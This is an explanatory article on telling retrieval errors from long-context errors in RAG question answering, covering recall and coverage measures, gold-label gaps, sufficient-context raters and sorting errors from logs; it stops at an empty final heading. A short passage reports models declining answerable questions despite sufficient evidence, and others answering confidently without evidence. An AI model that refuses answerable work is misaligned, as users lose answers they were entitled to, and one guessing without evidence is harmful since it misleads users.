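# Telling retrieval errors from long-context errors in question answering

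## How a question-answering system reaches a wrong answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever finds passages in a collection of documents, and a language model called the reader uses them to answer a question. The reader's input is everything it receives for one question, including the question itself and the passages. Organisations use RAG when the answer lies in text that the model did not see in training, such as company records or recent news, or when users want to check an answer against its source.

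Either the search or the reader can cause a wrong answer. A retrieval error occurs when the search fails to deliver evidence that the question needs. A long-context error occurs when the reader receives the evidence but fails to use it correctly in a long input, though it would have done so in a short one. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, object that evaluators typically score only the final answer, which does not distinguish the two errors.

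### From question to graded answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages, often of a few hundred tokens each. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in English it averages about four characters. Banerjee and colleagues, for instance, split 609 news articles, about 1.2 million tokens in all, into 6,296 overlapping passages of 256 tokens.

The retriever scores passages for relevance to the question and ranks them. Some retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Others, called dense retrievers, convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then rank passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the best candidates and drops the weakest. The top k passages then go to the reader, where k is a number the designer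 chooses.

The length of the input depends largely on k. Banerjee and colleagues tried values from 4 to 200, which with 256-token passages means about 1,000 to 51,000 tokens. The input cannot exceed the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which would hold about a tenth of that news collection. Some models accept a million tokens or more. They also gave the models whole Wikipedia articles instead of short passages, so each extra search result added much more to the input.

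Finally, the reader writes its answer, and a grader compares it with a reference answer. The grader may be either a simple program that counts matching words or another language model.

### Five ways to get Luahoko wrong

Li and colleagues illustrate the limits of a single search with the question "What continent is the country encompassing Luahoko located in?" Answering it requires knowing that Luahoko is an island in Tonga and that Tonga is in Oceania. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires combining facts that are usually in different documents.

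In the simplest failure, the system does not retrieve one of the facts it needs. The question does not contain the word "Tonga", so a passage that places Tonga in Oceania may score low. A system that searches once could easily return the passage on Luahoko, a few more on neighbouring islets, and nothing about Tonga's continent.

Retrieval errors can arise when documents are split, retrieved or reranked. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors of a realistic RAG system to the stage that caused them. In one case, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage containing the answer mentioned only "the country", because splitting had separated it from the text that named the Philippines, and the retriever ranked it too low. In another case, the retriever found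 the length of a defendant's prison sentence, but the reranker discarded it. Both count as retrieval errors because the evidence never reached the reader.

If both passages arrive among two hundred others, the reader may still fail to find them, which is a locating failure. Li and colleagues report such a case with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The model had to give the nickname of the state that John Kerry's running mate had represented in the Senate. It correctly identified the running mate as John Edwards and the state as North Carolina, and it noted two slogans from the state's licence plates. But it concluded that the articles gave no nickname, though the input contained text about the "Old North State".

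A reader can also find both facts and still answer wrongly, which is a use failure. For example, it might write that Luahoko belongs to Tonga and then answer "Polynesia", which is a region, not a continent. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They gave a model the conditions x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asked for x3. The model correctly answered 146. When they put 25,000 blank-space tokens between the problem and the question, the model restated every condition and derived that x2 is 100, but three steps later wrote that x2 was unknown.

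Their larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, could recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems that Du and colleagues had padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%. Because the model recited and answered in separate runs, this is strong but not quite conclusive evidence that it had the facts available while answering. The effect varies widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost only one percentage point on that task with blank-space padding of the same length.

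A reader may also answer from facts it absorbed in training instead of from the documents. If the collection contained a fictional article that moved Tonga to another continent, a reader told to go by the text might still answer "Oceania". Banerjee and colleagues tested this by planting facts in long texts, some that agreed with common knowledge and some that contradicted it. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, answered 79% of questions correctly when the planted fact agreed with common knowledge and 72% when it did not. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 28% and 8%.

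A reader's memory can also hide a retrieval error. A reader that receives only the Luahoko passage, but learned in training that Tonga is in Oceania, will answer correctly even though the search missed half the evidence. This is not rare, as every model that Li and colleagues tested closed-book, meaning without any documents, scored above zero on their questions.

The fifth possibility is that the grader marked down a correct answer. Many schoolbooks list Australia, not Oceania, among the seven continents, so whether "Australia" is a wrong answer for Luahoko depends on who wrote the reference answer. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in which GPT-5 dated the founding of the Brazilian republic to "15 November 1889" and the reference answer was "1889". Their scoring measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the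 reference's words that appear in the answer. Here those shares are one third and one, so the correct date scores only 0.5 out of 1.

Language models make mistakes as graders too. Leung and colleagues checked 406 answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong and confirmed that 377 were wrong, so the grader was mistaken about roughly 7% of them. Because they checked only answers marked wrong, the result does not measure how often the grader accepted wrong answers.

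### Two meanings of "retrieval"

Researchers use "retrieval" for two different acts. Du and colleagues put "Perfect Retrieval" in their title, and Banerjee and colleagues call retrieval the bottleneck in theirs, so someone who read only the titles might think the two groups were measuring the same thing.

Du and colleagues use "retrieval" as research on long inputs usually does, to mean a model's ability to attend to and recite text already in its input. They warn in a footnote against confusing this with the search step in RAG. Banerjee and colleagues use the word in their title for that search step, but when they later discuss whether models cite both of two planted facts, they call that retrieval too.

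From here on, "retrieval" means searching a collection of documents, and "locating" means finding text inside the input. A reader that overlooks the Tonga passage in its input has therefore made a locating error, not a retrieval error, whatever term a paper uses for it.

### What makes something a cause

A fault that appears in a system's records did not necessarily cause the wrong answer. The log may show that the Tonga passage was missing from the input both when the reader wrongly answered "Africa" and when it correctly answered "Oceania" from memory.

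In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) point out that without a known intervention, a suspicious step in a system's record could be the cause of the failure, a consequence of something earlier, or harmless. So they deliberately corrupt one step in systems that search several times, let the system continue from there, and check whether the final answer is still correct. Sometimes the system recovers, in which case the planted fault caused no error.

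When a system that searches once answers a question wrongly, retrieval counts as a cause of the error if the answer would have been correct with complete evidence in an input of the same length. Input length counts as a cause if the answer would have been correct with the same retrieved evidence in a short input. Evaluators approximate these conditions by editing the input and asking the question again. For example, they can create a repaired input by inserting the missing evidence and removing an equal amount of other text.

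R(e, n) is 1 if the reader answers correctly with evidence e in an input of length n, and 0 otherwise. The original run gave a wrong answer with the retrieved evidence in a long input, so R(retrieved, long) = 0. Retrieval is a cause of the error if R(complete, long) = 1, and length is a cause if R(retrieved, short) = 1.

Under these definitions, a wrong answer can be both a retrieval error and a long-context error. Suppose the search returns 200 passages. The Luahoko passage is deep in the pile, no passage gives the continent of Tonga, and one near the top is about the Tonga people of Zambia and Zimbabwe, who have no connection with the island country. The reader answers "Africa". If an evaluator replaces one irrelevant passage with a statement that the Kingdom of Tonga is in Oceania, the reader may well get it right. If the evaluator instead provides only the Luahoko passage, the evidence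 is still incomplete, but the reader may also get it right because the misleading passage is gone and it can recall the continent from memory. If either change alone would correct the answer, both faults were causes.

The reverse happens too. With a reader that had no memory of Tonga and would have overlooked the Luahoko passage anyway, neither change alone would help, and an evaluator who tried them one at a time would wrongly clear both. Running the combination as well sorts this out:

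| Complete evidence, long input | Retrieved evidence, short input | Complete evidence, short input | What the pattern means |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | correct | Retrieval is a cause; length is not |
| wrong | correct | correct | Length is a cause; retrieval is not |
| correct | correct | correct | Both are causes, and either repair is enough |
| wrong | wrong | correct | Only the two repairs together work |
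| wrong | wrong | wrong | Neither repair helps; suspect reasoning, memory or grading |

If the search already delivered sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer, there is usually nothing to complete. The first column then repeats the original wrong answer, and the possible causes are length and whatever the last row covers. Shortening a real input also removes misleading passages, such as the one on the Zambian Tonga, so it cannot separate their effect from that of length. The experiment with blank space shows that length can cause harm even without misleading passages.

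Some diagnostic tools assign each error a single cause. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a visual system for comparing RAG set-ups, runs each wrong answer through a fixed order of checks and records one primary failure point. The counts therefore add up to the number of errors, which is convenient for a dashboard. But the "Africa" answer above has two causes, and the order of the checks determines which one is recorded. Leung and colleagues also label the stage responsible for each error, but they state that error types often occur together because early faults cause later ones.

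### Why the diagnosis matters

Raising k, the number of results retrieved, recovers some missing passages but not all. With a dense retriever, Li and colleagues found that the top 10 results contained on average 45% of the articles a question needed, and the top 160 contained 61%.

More results also mean a longer input. Li and colleagues tested the effect of length by putting all the needed articles into every input and filling the rest with the highest-ranking irrelevant ones. All twelve models did worse at 128,000 tokens than with the needed articles alone. On a scale of 100, the F1 score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 76 to 67 and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 68 to 26. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the model and the material. Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly in texts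 of up to a million characters, though the filler sentences in that test looked nothing like the evidence.

Raising k can improve retrieval and worsen reading, with little net change in accuracy. In an invented example, raising k from 10 to 100 lifts the share of questions with complete evidence from 50% to 70%, while the reader's success rate on those questions drops from 90% to 60%. Ignoring lucky answers from memory, overall accuracy goes from 45% to 42%. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would miss both changes and probably conclude that k hardly matters. The sensible next step would be to keep the wider search and add a reranker that trims what the reader receives.

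Leung and colleagues tried something close to the standard fix on a real system. They changed how it split documents and increased the number of passages it retrieved and passed on, and total errors on their English test set fell from 832 to 534. Errors that their classifier traced to splitting, searching and reranking fell from 560 to 246, while those it traced to the reader rose from 272 to 288. The classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time, so the small rise in reader errors means little, but the fall in the other errors is much too large to dismiss. As a result, the reader's share of the errors grew from about a third to more than half.

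## Check whether the search delivered the needed evidence

To diagnose a wrong answer, an evaluator must first find out whether the evidence reached the reader model. The easiest method is to compare what the system retrieved with the gold evidence, the passages that annotators marked as needed to answer the question. Many public question sets include these labels.

### Counting gold passages

For one question, let G be the set of gold passages and Tₖ the set of k passages the search ranked highest. Vertical bars give the number of passages in a set, and G ∩ Tₖ is the set of gold passages among those k.

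- Recall at k = |G ∩ Tₖ| / |G|, usually averaged over all questions.
- Any-gold coverage at k = the share of questions for which |G ∩ Tₖ| ≥ 1.
- All-gold coverage at k = the share of questions for which |G ∩ Tₖ| = |G|.

If a search for the Luahoko question returns the passage on the island but not the one on Tonga's continent, recall is 0.5, and the question counts towards any-gold coverage but not all-gold coverage.

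Searches with the same average recall can find complete evidence for different numbers of questions. If each question needs two passages, a search that finds one passage for every question has a recall of 50%, and so does a search that finds both passages for half the questions and neither for the rest. The first search has an all-gold coverage of 0%, and the second has 50%. The 45% that Li and colleagues reported for the top 10 results is an average recall, so it does not show how many questions had complete evidence.

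Coverage should be measured on the input the reader received, not on the raw search results, because a system may drop passages in between. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examines systems that must fit their passages into a limited input. On HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions about Wikipedia, the answer text was lost during packing in 27% of the cases where the search had found every gold passage.

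### Why complete evidence is rare

Suppose a search finds each needed fact with probability p, independently of the others. It then finds all n facts with probability pⁿ and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5 and three needed facts, the search finds at least one for 87.5% of questions but all three for only 12.5%. Even with p = 0.8, it finds every needed fact for only 51% of questions that need three and 41% of questions that need four.

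Banerjee and colleagues measured any-gold and all-gold coverage on MULTIHOP-RAG, a benchmark whose questions each need two to four facts from different news articles. For each of the 2,255 answerable questions, they ranked the news collection's 256-token passages. The top 10 passages contained at least one gold fact for 82% of questions and all the gold facts for 19%. For the benchmark's inference questions, the top 10 contained all the gold facts only 8% of the time. The top 100 passages contained at least one gold fact for 100% of questions and all the gold facts for 71%.

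For 50 of these questions, they also counted the share of individual facts that the search found, which allows a rough check on the formula:

| k | Facts found (p) | p² | p³ | Questions with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 13% | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| 25 | 68% | 46% | 32% | 44% |
| 50 | 76% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| 100 | 84% | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| 200 | 96% | 93% | 89% | 90% |

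The formula matches the overall pattern. If the search found each fact independently, the last column would be somewhat below p², because some questions need three or four facts. At small k, however, it is at or slightly above p². This may be because some questions are easier to search for than others, so the search tends to find their facts together, but a sample of 50 is too small to be sure.

Accuracy can exceed all-gold coverage, the share of questions for which the search delivers every gold fact. Banerjee and colleagues treat this coverage as a ceiling only on answers that rest faithfully on the retrieved text, and only if the annotations are exhaustive and every annotated fact is necessary. In their results at k = 4, the search delivered all the gold facts for 14% of the 50 questions, yet GPT-5 answered 58% correctly. It therefore answered at least 22 questions correctly without the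 full gold evidence. Memory and lucky guesses probably explain some of these, but GPT-5 may also have used passages that answer the question and have no gold label.

### Where gold labels mislead

Annotators can only mark passages they have seen. In a large collection, other passages may contain the same fact, and a better search is more likely to find them. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) measured this effect on RECOR, a set of multi-turn conversations, using four search methods of increasing quality. Among the inputs whose five documents included no gold document, a language model judged that 28% still contained the reference answer with the weakest search and 72% with the strongest.

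In one case, a user asked why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returned a document explaining that the meters rely on an enzyme specific to glucose, which answers the question. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the search did not return it, so the search was labeled a miss.

The judge might have been too generous towards text on the right topic, so Kochergin and Konovalov tested this by giving the inputs to a small reader, Qwen3-4B. Given no-gold inputs, it answered 62–67% of questions correctly when the judge had called the input sufficient and 23–30% when the judge had called it insufficient. The pattern also appeared on MTRAG, a conversation dataset with human gold labels, where the share of no-gold inputs that contained the answer rose from 23% to about 40% as the search improved.

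Much of this increase occurs because fewer inputs truly lack the answer as the search improves, so gaps in the labels account for a larger share of the apparent misses. The increase still matters because those apparent misses are what an evaluator is trying to diagnose. On RECOR, the labels overstated the number of insufficient inputs by a factor of 1.6 for the weakest search and 3.8 for the strongest. A team that counts retrieval errors from gold labels may therefore underestimate how much an upgraded retriever improved.

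Gold labels can also err in the other direction, when a retrieved gold passage lacks the needed fact. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, split questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions, into single steps. They asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the passages retrieved so far answered each step. For 27% of 6,401 steps, the system had retrieved the gold passage but GPT-4.1-mini did not find the fact. The figure was about 9% under a stricter, step-by-step test of whether the search had found the gold passage.

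Mo and colleagues conclude that the passages lack the facts, but their judge leaned towards that verdict. It agreed with human labels on 92% of 200 steps, and in 12 of the 16 disagreements it labelled the step unanswerable while the human labelled it answerable. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, and may still be a little high.

Some evaluators ignore passage labels and check whether the answer string appears in the input. This check accepts passages that contain the answer but do not support it. For the Luahoko question, an article about football in Oceania contains the right word but nothing about Tonga's location. On MuSiQue, Mo and colleagues found the expected answer somewhere in the retrieved text for 59.8% of steps, but their judge rated only 49.1% answerable. The string check also fails when the answer never appears verbatim, as with yes-or-no questions or questions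 that require arithmetic.

### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether the input contains enough information to answer the question, without using the labels. They call the documents in the input the context, and define it as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

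Retrieved text can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about the "page not found" error that asks which laboratory's room 404 held the database of error messages. A paragraph that explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but does not help answer the question, while one that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

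The definition resembles entailment, an older test of whether a text supports a particular answer. An evaluator needs that answer in advance to test entailment, whereas sufficient context requires only that some answer exists. A context that entails an answer to the question is sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the particular answer being checked. For example, passages that place Luahoko in Tonga and Tonga in Oceania are sufficient, but they do not entail the reference answer if it is "Australia". The context would still be sufficient if the second passage were a fictional article that placed Tonga in Africa, because the definition does not require the answer to be true.

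Rating whether a context is sufficient does not require a reference answer, so an evaluator can rate questions from real users that have no reference answers, and mistakes in reference answers do not affect the ratings. The drawback is that a sufficient context may contain a false answer, and a reader model that repeats it has not misread the context.

Joren and colleagues treat ambiguity in the question and in the context separately. If the question is ambiguous, the context must resolve the ambiguity and provide the answer. For example, the context for "What sport does Mia play?" is sufficient if the documents describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, because this answers the question for either Mia. If the context is ambiguous, it must contain enough information to choose between the possible answers. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough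 to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would resolve this.

For multi-hop questions, the context must supply the connections between facts. For example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish that Bob was. But the rater may use some general knowledge, since the conclusion about Ali depends on knowing that no train runs from Texas to France. The definition does not specify how much general knowledge is allowed. On a strict reading, the passage placing Luahoko in Tonga is not sufficient on its own, but many people know where Tonga is, so two careful people could disagree. A rater's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on which reading the human labellers adopted.

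### How well the automatic rater works

Joren and colleagues automated the judgement with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They prompted it to break the question into steps, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer each step and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. They tested this rater on 115 question-context pairs that people had labelled, about 55% of them sufficient, and compared it with simpler methods. In the table, precision is the share of "sufficient" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that the method labelled sufficient.

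| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Needs a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompt with one worked example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompt without an example | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Checking for the answer string | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | Yes |

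The entailment model has high precision and low recall, as expected from the definition. The string check does surprisingly well, giving only 14 fewer correct verdicts than the best rater. The test also has only 115 cases, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 87% to 96% around the 93% figure.

FLAMe also cannot take in long contexts, so Joren and colleagues split them into 1,600-token pieces and counted a context as sufficient if any single piece was. For multi-hop questions, this method can miss evidence that is spread across two pieces.

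### Why the rater rejected most of MuSiQue

Joren and colleagues then used the Gemini rater on three question sets. It rated 77.4% of contexts sufficient in FreshQA, where people had picked the web pages by hand. The share was about 44% in HotpotQA, where the context was the top five search results, and 44.6% in MuSiQue.

The MuSiQue result is odd because no search was involved. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni et al., 2025) describes the dataset as supplying 20 passages with each question, including one gold passage for every hop. If the labels are right, every context is sufficient, and a rater that recognises 93.5% of sufficient contexts should have rejected about 6.5% of them. Either truncation removed evidence, the rater is much worse on MuSiQue than on its test cases, or the gold passages often lack the evidence they are labelled as containing.

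Truncation is the easiest to rule out. Joren and colleagues cut the contexts off at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made practically no difference.

The evidence against the rater is much stronger. Its 115 test cases included some multi-hop questions, but they came from other datasets. Yun and Kim (2026), in *IterCOMP*, tested GPT-4o, another model from 2024, without making it read documents. They gave it every intermediate question and answer for a MuSiQue question and asked whether this was enough to answer the original. It wrongly said no for 18% of two-hop, 28% of three-hop and 32% of four-hop questions. When later steps were missing, it correctly said no 98% of the time. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ran the prompt from Joren and colleagues on GPT-4o and measured 84% accuracy on HotpotQA but only 65% on MuSiQue.

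People seem to do better on these questions. In *MuSiQue* (2021), 7 of the 15 candidates for crowd work scored above 75 out of 100 on both answering questions and identifying the supporting passages. That would be hard if most questions lacked their evidence. GPT-4o also correctly answered 61% of the questions whose contexts the rater had rejected, although memory could account for some of those answers.

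Missing evidence in the dataset probably explains some of the rejections too. If 9% of steps lack their fact, as the stricter count by Mo and colleagues suggests, and the gaps are independent, then 17% of two-hop questions and 31% of four-hop questions have incomplete evidence. Across MuSiQue's mix of questions, the average is about 22%, which is far short of 55%, and their strict judge may have inflated it. The most likely explanation is that most of the rejections were mistakes by the rater. To determine the split between the two causes, people would have to label a sample of the rejected contexts.

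### Newer raters and how to check them

A newer model did better on the same kind of test. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) ran the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, using MuSiQue's paired answerable and unanswerable versions of each question. The model rated the answerable version higher in 78.8% of pairs, counting ties as half. For a rater that answers only yes or no, this figure equals its accuracy on the pairs. Jain and Garimella had measured 59.5% for GPT-4o on MuSiQue's paired questions, after removing those that GPT-4o could answer from memory.

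In some of the pairs, the answer string appears in both versions, so checking for the string does no better than chance. GPT-6 Luna still got 73.0% on these pairs. Its average over six datasets was 78.4%, against 83.7% for RINSE, a much smaller scorer built by Chen and colleagues. RINSE produces a score instead of a verdict, so the user must choose a cut-off.

Several raters are more likely to reject sufficient evidence than to accept insufficient evidence. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) called 31.6% of sufficient HotpotQA contexts insufficient, but only 6.4% of insufficient ones sufficient. In a comparison with 226 human ratings in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025), a language model recognised only 40% of the sub-questions that people considered answerable. Using raters like these would lead an evaluator to count too many retrieval errors. Small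 models can make the opposite mistake. When Kochergin and Konovalov showed their judges documents retrieved for unrelated conversations, four small models called 7–31% of these contexts sufficient, while the larger Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858.

Published accuracy can also be misleading because test makers usually create insufficient contexts by editing sufficient ones, and the edits leave traces. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) broke the chain of evidence in 2,214 HotpotQA questions by replacing the linking name in one passage. For the Luahoko question, this would mean changing "Tonga" to another country in the passage that gives Tonga's continent. A scorer that measures only how predictable each passage's wording is, without connecting the passages, distinguished the intact version from the broken one in 99.7% of pairs. A rater could therefore score well by detecting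 edits, which real search failures don't contain.

Evaluators should measure a rater's accuracy on inputs from their own system. They can give it evidence-only inputs, which contain all the gold evidence and nothing else. A verdict of "insufficient" on these usually means that the rater is too strict. They can also give it inputs retrieved for unrelated questions, where "sufficient" is almost certainly wrong. People should also label a sample of ordinary inputs, with enough multi-hop questions to measure the rater's accuracy on those separately.

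It also helps to run the rater several times on each input. Jain and Garimella asked a model how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour and supplied an article reporting that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The model rated the article sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. Across their test questions, the share with conflicting verdicts levelled off after about four runs.

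## Sort wrong answers using the logs

An evaluator who knows which inputs contained enough evidence can sort a system's failures without running it again. The log must include the question, the exact text the reader received, the reader's answer and the grader's verdict. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates evidence lost during packing from retrieval failure and generation failure. An evaluator who checked only the search results would count these losses as reader errors.

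The grader should separate wrong answers from abstentions, in which the reader declines to answer. Crossing the three outcomes with the two verdicts on the evidence gives six cells:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | The reader probably used the evidence, though memory or luck is possible | Reader error, or a faulty reference answer | The reader missed the evidence or was too cautious |
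| Insufficient evidence | Memory, a lucky guess or a mislabelled input | Retrieval error, and the reader should have declined | Retrieval error that the reader handled properly |

The "wrong" and "abstained" answers in the top row include all errors caused by length alone, along with reasoning mistakes and mix-ups with distractors. Their total is therefore an upper bound on long-context errors and is usually well above the true number.

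Abstentions are easy to miss because a reader may decline by denying the question's premise, for example by replying that no such island exists. In tests without documents in *DeclineCraft* (2026), 9 of 14 model families did this more often than they abstained outright. Some models are also more cautious than others. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of questions despite having sufficient information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

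Evaluators should separate questions that have no answer in the collection from the rest, because a system that declines to answer after a failed search can be marked correct on them. Banerjee and colleagues asked 50 questions about research papers, 12 of them unanswerable. Readers that received three retrieved paragraphs declined 24–40% of the answerable questions, while readers that received eleven whole papers declined 13–18%. Declining was the right response to the unanswerable questions, so the two set-ups' overall scores looked about equal.

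### Accuracy with and without sufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues sorted the answers of several models from 2024 in this way. The cleanest results come from the 115 inputs that people had labelled, 63 of them sufficient and 52 insufficient. Converted from percentages to numbers of questions, they are:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | wrong | abstained | Insufficient: correct | wrong | abstained |
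|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 16 | 2 | 5 | 18 | 29 |

Every model read the same inputs, but counting only their wrong answers would lead to very different diagnoses. Inputs with insufficient evidence produced 19 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21 wrong answers but only 8 of GPT-4o's 16, mainly because GPT-4o declined to answer more often when the evidence was missing and guessed more often when it was present. To measure how often the search failed, an evaluator has to count all 52 insufficient inputs, including those where the model declined to answer or happened to answer correctly.

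Even with sufficient evidence, the models failed on 14–29% of questions, counting abstentions as failures. Joren and colleagues examined such errors and found two recurring causes. Sometimes the reference answer conflicted with the source documents, so the error was not the reader's. In other cases the reader did not combine the facts it was given, typically in questions that required multi-hop reasoning or arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not identify the cause of many other errors.

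Models often answered even when the evidence was insufficient. Supplying documents seems to have made this more common. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84% to 52%. Models from 2025 still do this. In *DeclineCraft*, Gemini 3 Flash declined only 71% of unanswerable questions after one search, and GPT-5 mini declined 70%.

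### Right answers without the evidence

Joren and colleagues used an automatic rater to label three larger question sets and found that the best models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient evidence. GPT-4o, for example, answered 89% of FreshQA questions correctly with sufficient evidence and 44% without it. On HotpotQA, the figures were 72% and 60%.

These rates are far above the 8–23% on the human-labelled inputs. Joren and colleagues chose those 115 questions to depend heavily on the documents, so memory helped less. The rater's mistakes probably explain much of the difference too, at least on MuSiQue, where the rater rejected 55% of contexts although perhaps only 22% lacked evidence. If so, about 60% of the rejected contexts were sufficient. GPT-4o scored 83% on the accepted contexts and 61% on the rejected ones. If it also scored 83% on the wrongly rejected contexts,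 it scored about 28% on the truly insufficient ones, close to its 23% on the human-labelled set. The real figure is likely somewhat higher, because the rater probably rejected harder contexts more often.

Joren and colleagues sorted the lucky correct answers into eight types, several of which involve chance. A reader has a 50% chance of guessing right on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year, and a fair chance when asked which of two bands has more members. If the question is ambiguous, the reader may guess the intended meaning.

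In other cases, the answer depends on both the documents and the reader's own knowledge. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the reader had to remember those. Another asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The documents described it as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, so the reader had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. A strict rater calls the documents in the second case insufficient, though many people would not.

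Some questions required too many steps, such as cross-checking lists of winners to find how many cyclists had won all three women's Grand Tour equivalents in the same year. It's debatable whether the evidence in that case was insufficient or only laborious to use. The remaining types are rater or grader mistakes, and questions the model could answer closed-book.

Joren and colleagues believe that closed-book knowledge explains most of the 35–62%. They also report that after they removed the questions each model could answer closed-book, models still got many insufficient cases right. Both can be true, because a closed-book test misses partial memory. For example, a model that has never heard of *Claudine's Return* fails the sitcom question without documents, but it may know the role once the documents name the actress. Models can also answer correctly by luck. With no documents, GPT-OSS-120B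 correctly answered 19.8% of the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, although the benchmark's newest pages postdate its training data.

A two-way label also groups inputs that have nothing on the subject with inputs that nearly answer the question. *CLADE* (2026) studies how passages that name the broad family an answer belongs to, but not the answer itself, lead models to guess. For the Luahoko question, a passage that placed the island in the South Pacific would rule out most continents. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) covers multi-part questions whose evidence covers only some parts, so the reader should answer those and decline the rest. Evaluators whose users ask such questions should label each part separately.

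### The recall-and-faithfulness rule

Many evaluation tools give each answer two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer the reader gave. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook, turn the two scores into a rule for wrong answers:

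- If recall is low, the error is a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness.
- If recall is adequate but faithfulness is low, the error is a generation failure, meaning that the reader is at fault.
- If both are adequate, the reference answer or the grader is probably wrong, and a person should look.

For example, an insurer's assistant might tell a claims officer that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater when an exclusion clause rules it out. If the clause was missing from the model's input, the team should check how the system splits and ranks documents. If the clause was in the input, the team should check the model or the prompt.

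In a test on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation and left 34 undetermined. It matched the planted cause in 91% of cases. If that figure counts the undetermined answers as misses, the rule was right on about 546 of the 566 it classified.

This result shows that the rule works when the scores behave as the simulation's designers assumed. It doesn't measure how accurate the scores are in a real system, where a language model usually estimates them. Suppose retrieval caused 300 of 600 wrong answers and the reader caused the other 300, and that the judge, like the one in *S2G-RAG*, rejects 31.6% of sufficient contexts and accepts 6.4% of insufficient ones. It would mislabel 95 reader errors as retrieval errors and 19 retrieval errors as reader errors. The evaluator would count 376 retrieval failures instead of 300,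 and only 81% of the labels would be correct, even if the rule made no mistakes.

The rule can also misclassify errors caused by misleading passages. Suppose the input contains the two passages needed for the Luahoko question and a third about the Tonga people of Zambia. A reader that answers "Africa" has relied on retrieved text, so a judge may well score the answer as faithful. Recall is also adequate, so an evaluator following the rule would then check the reference answer, even though the reader used the wrong passage.

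### Sorting errors by type

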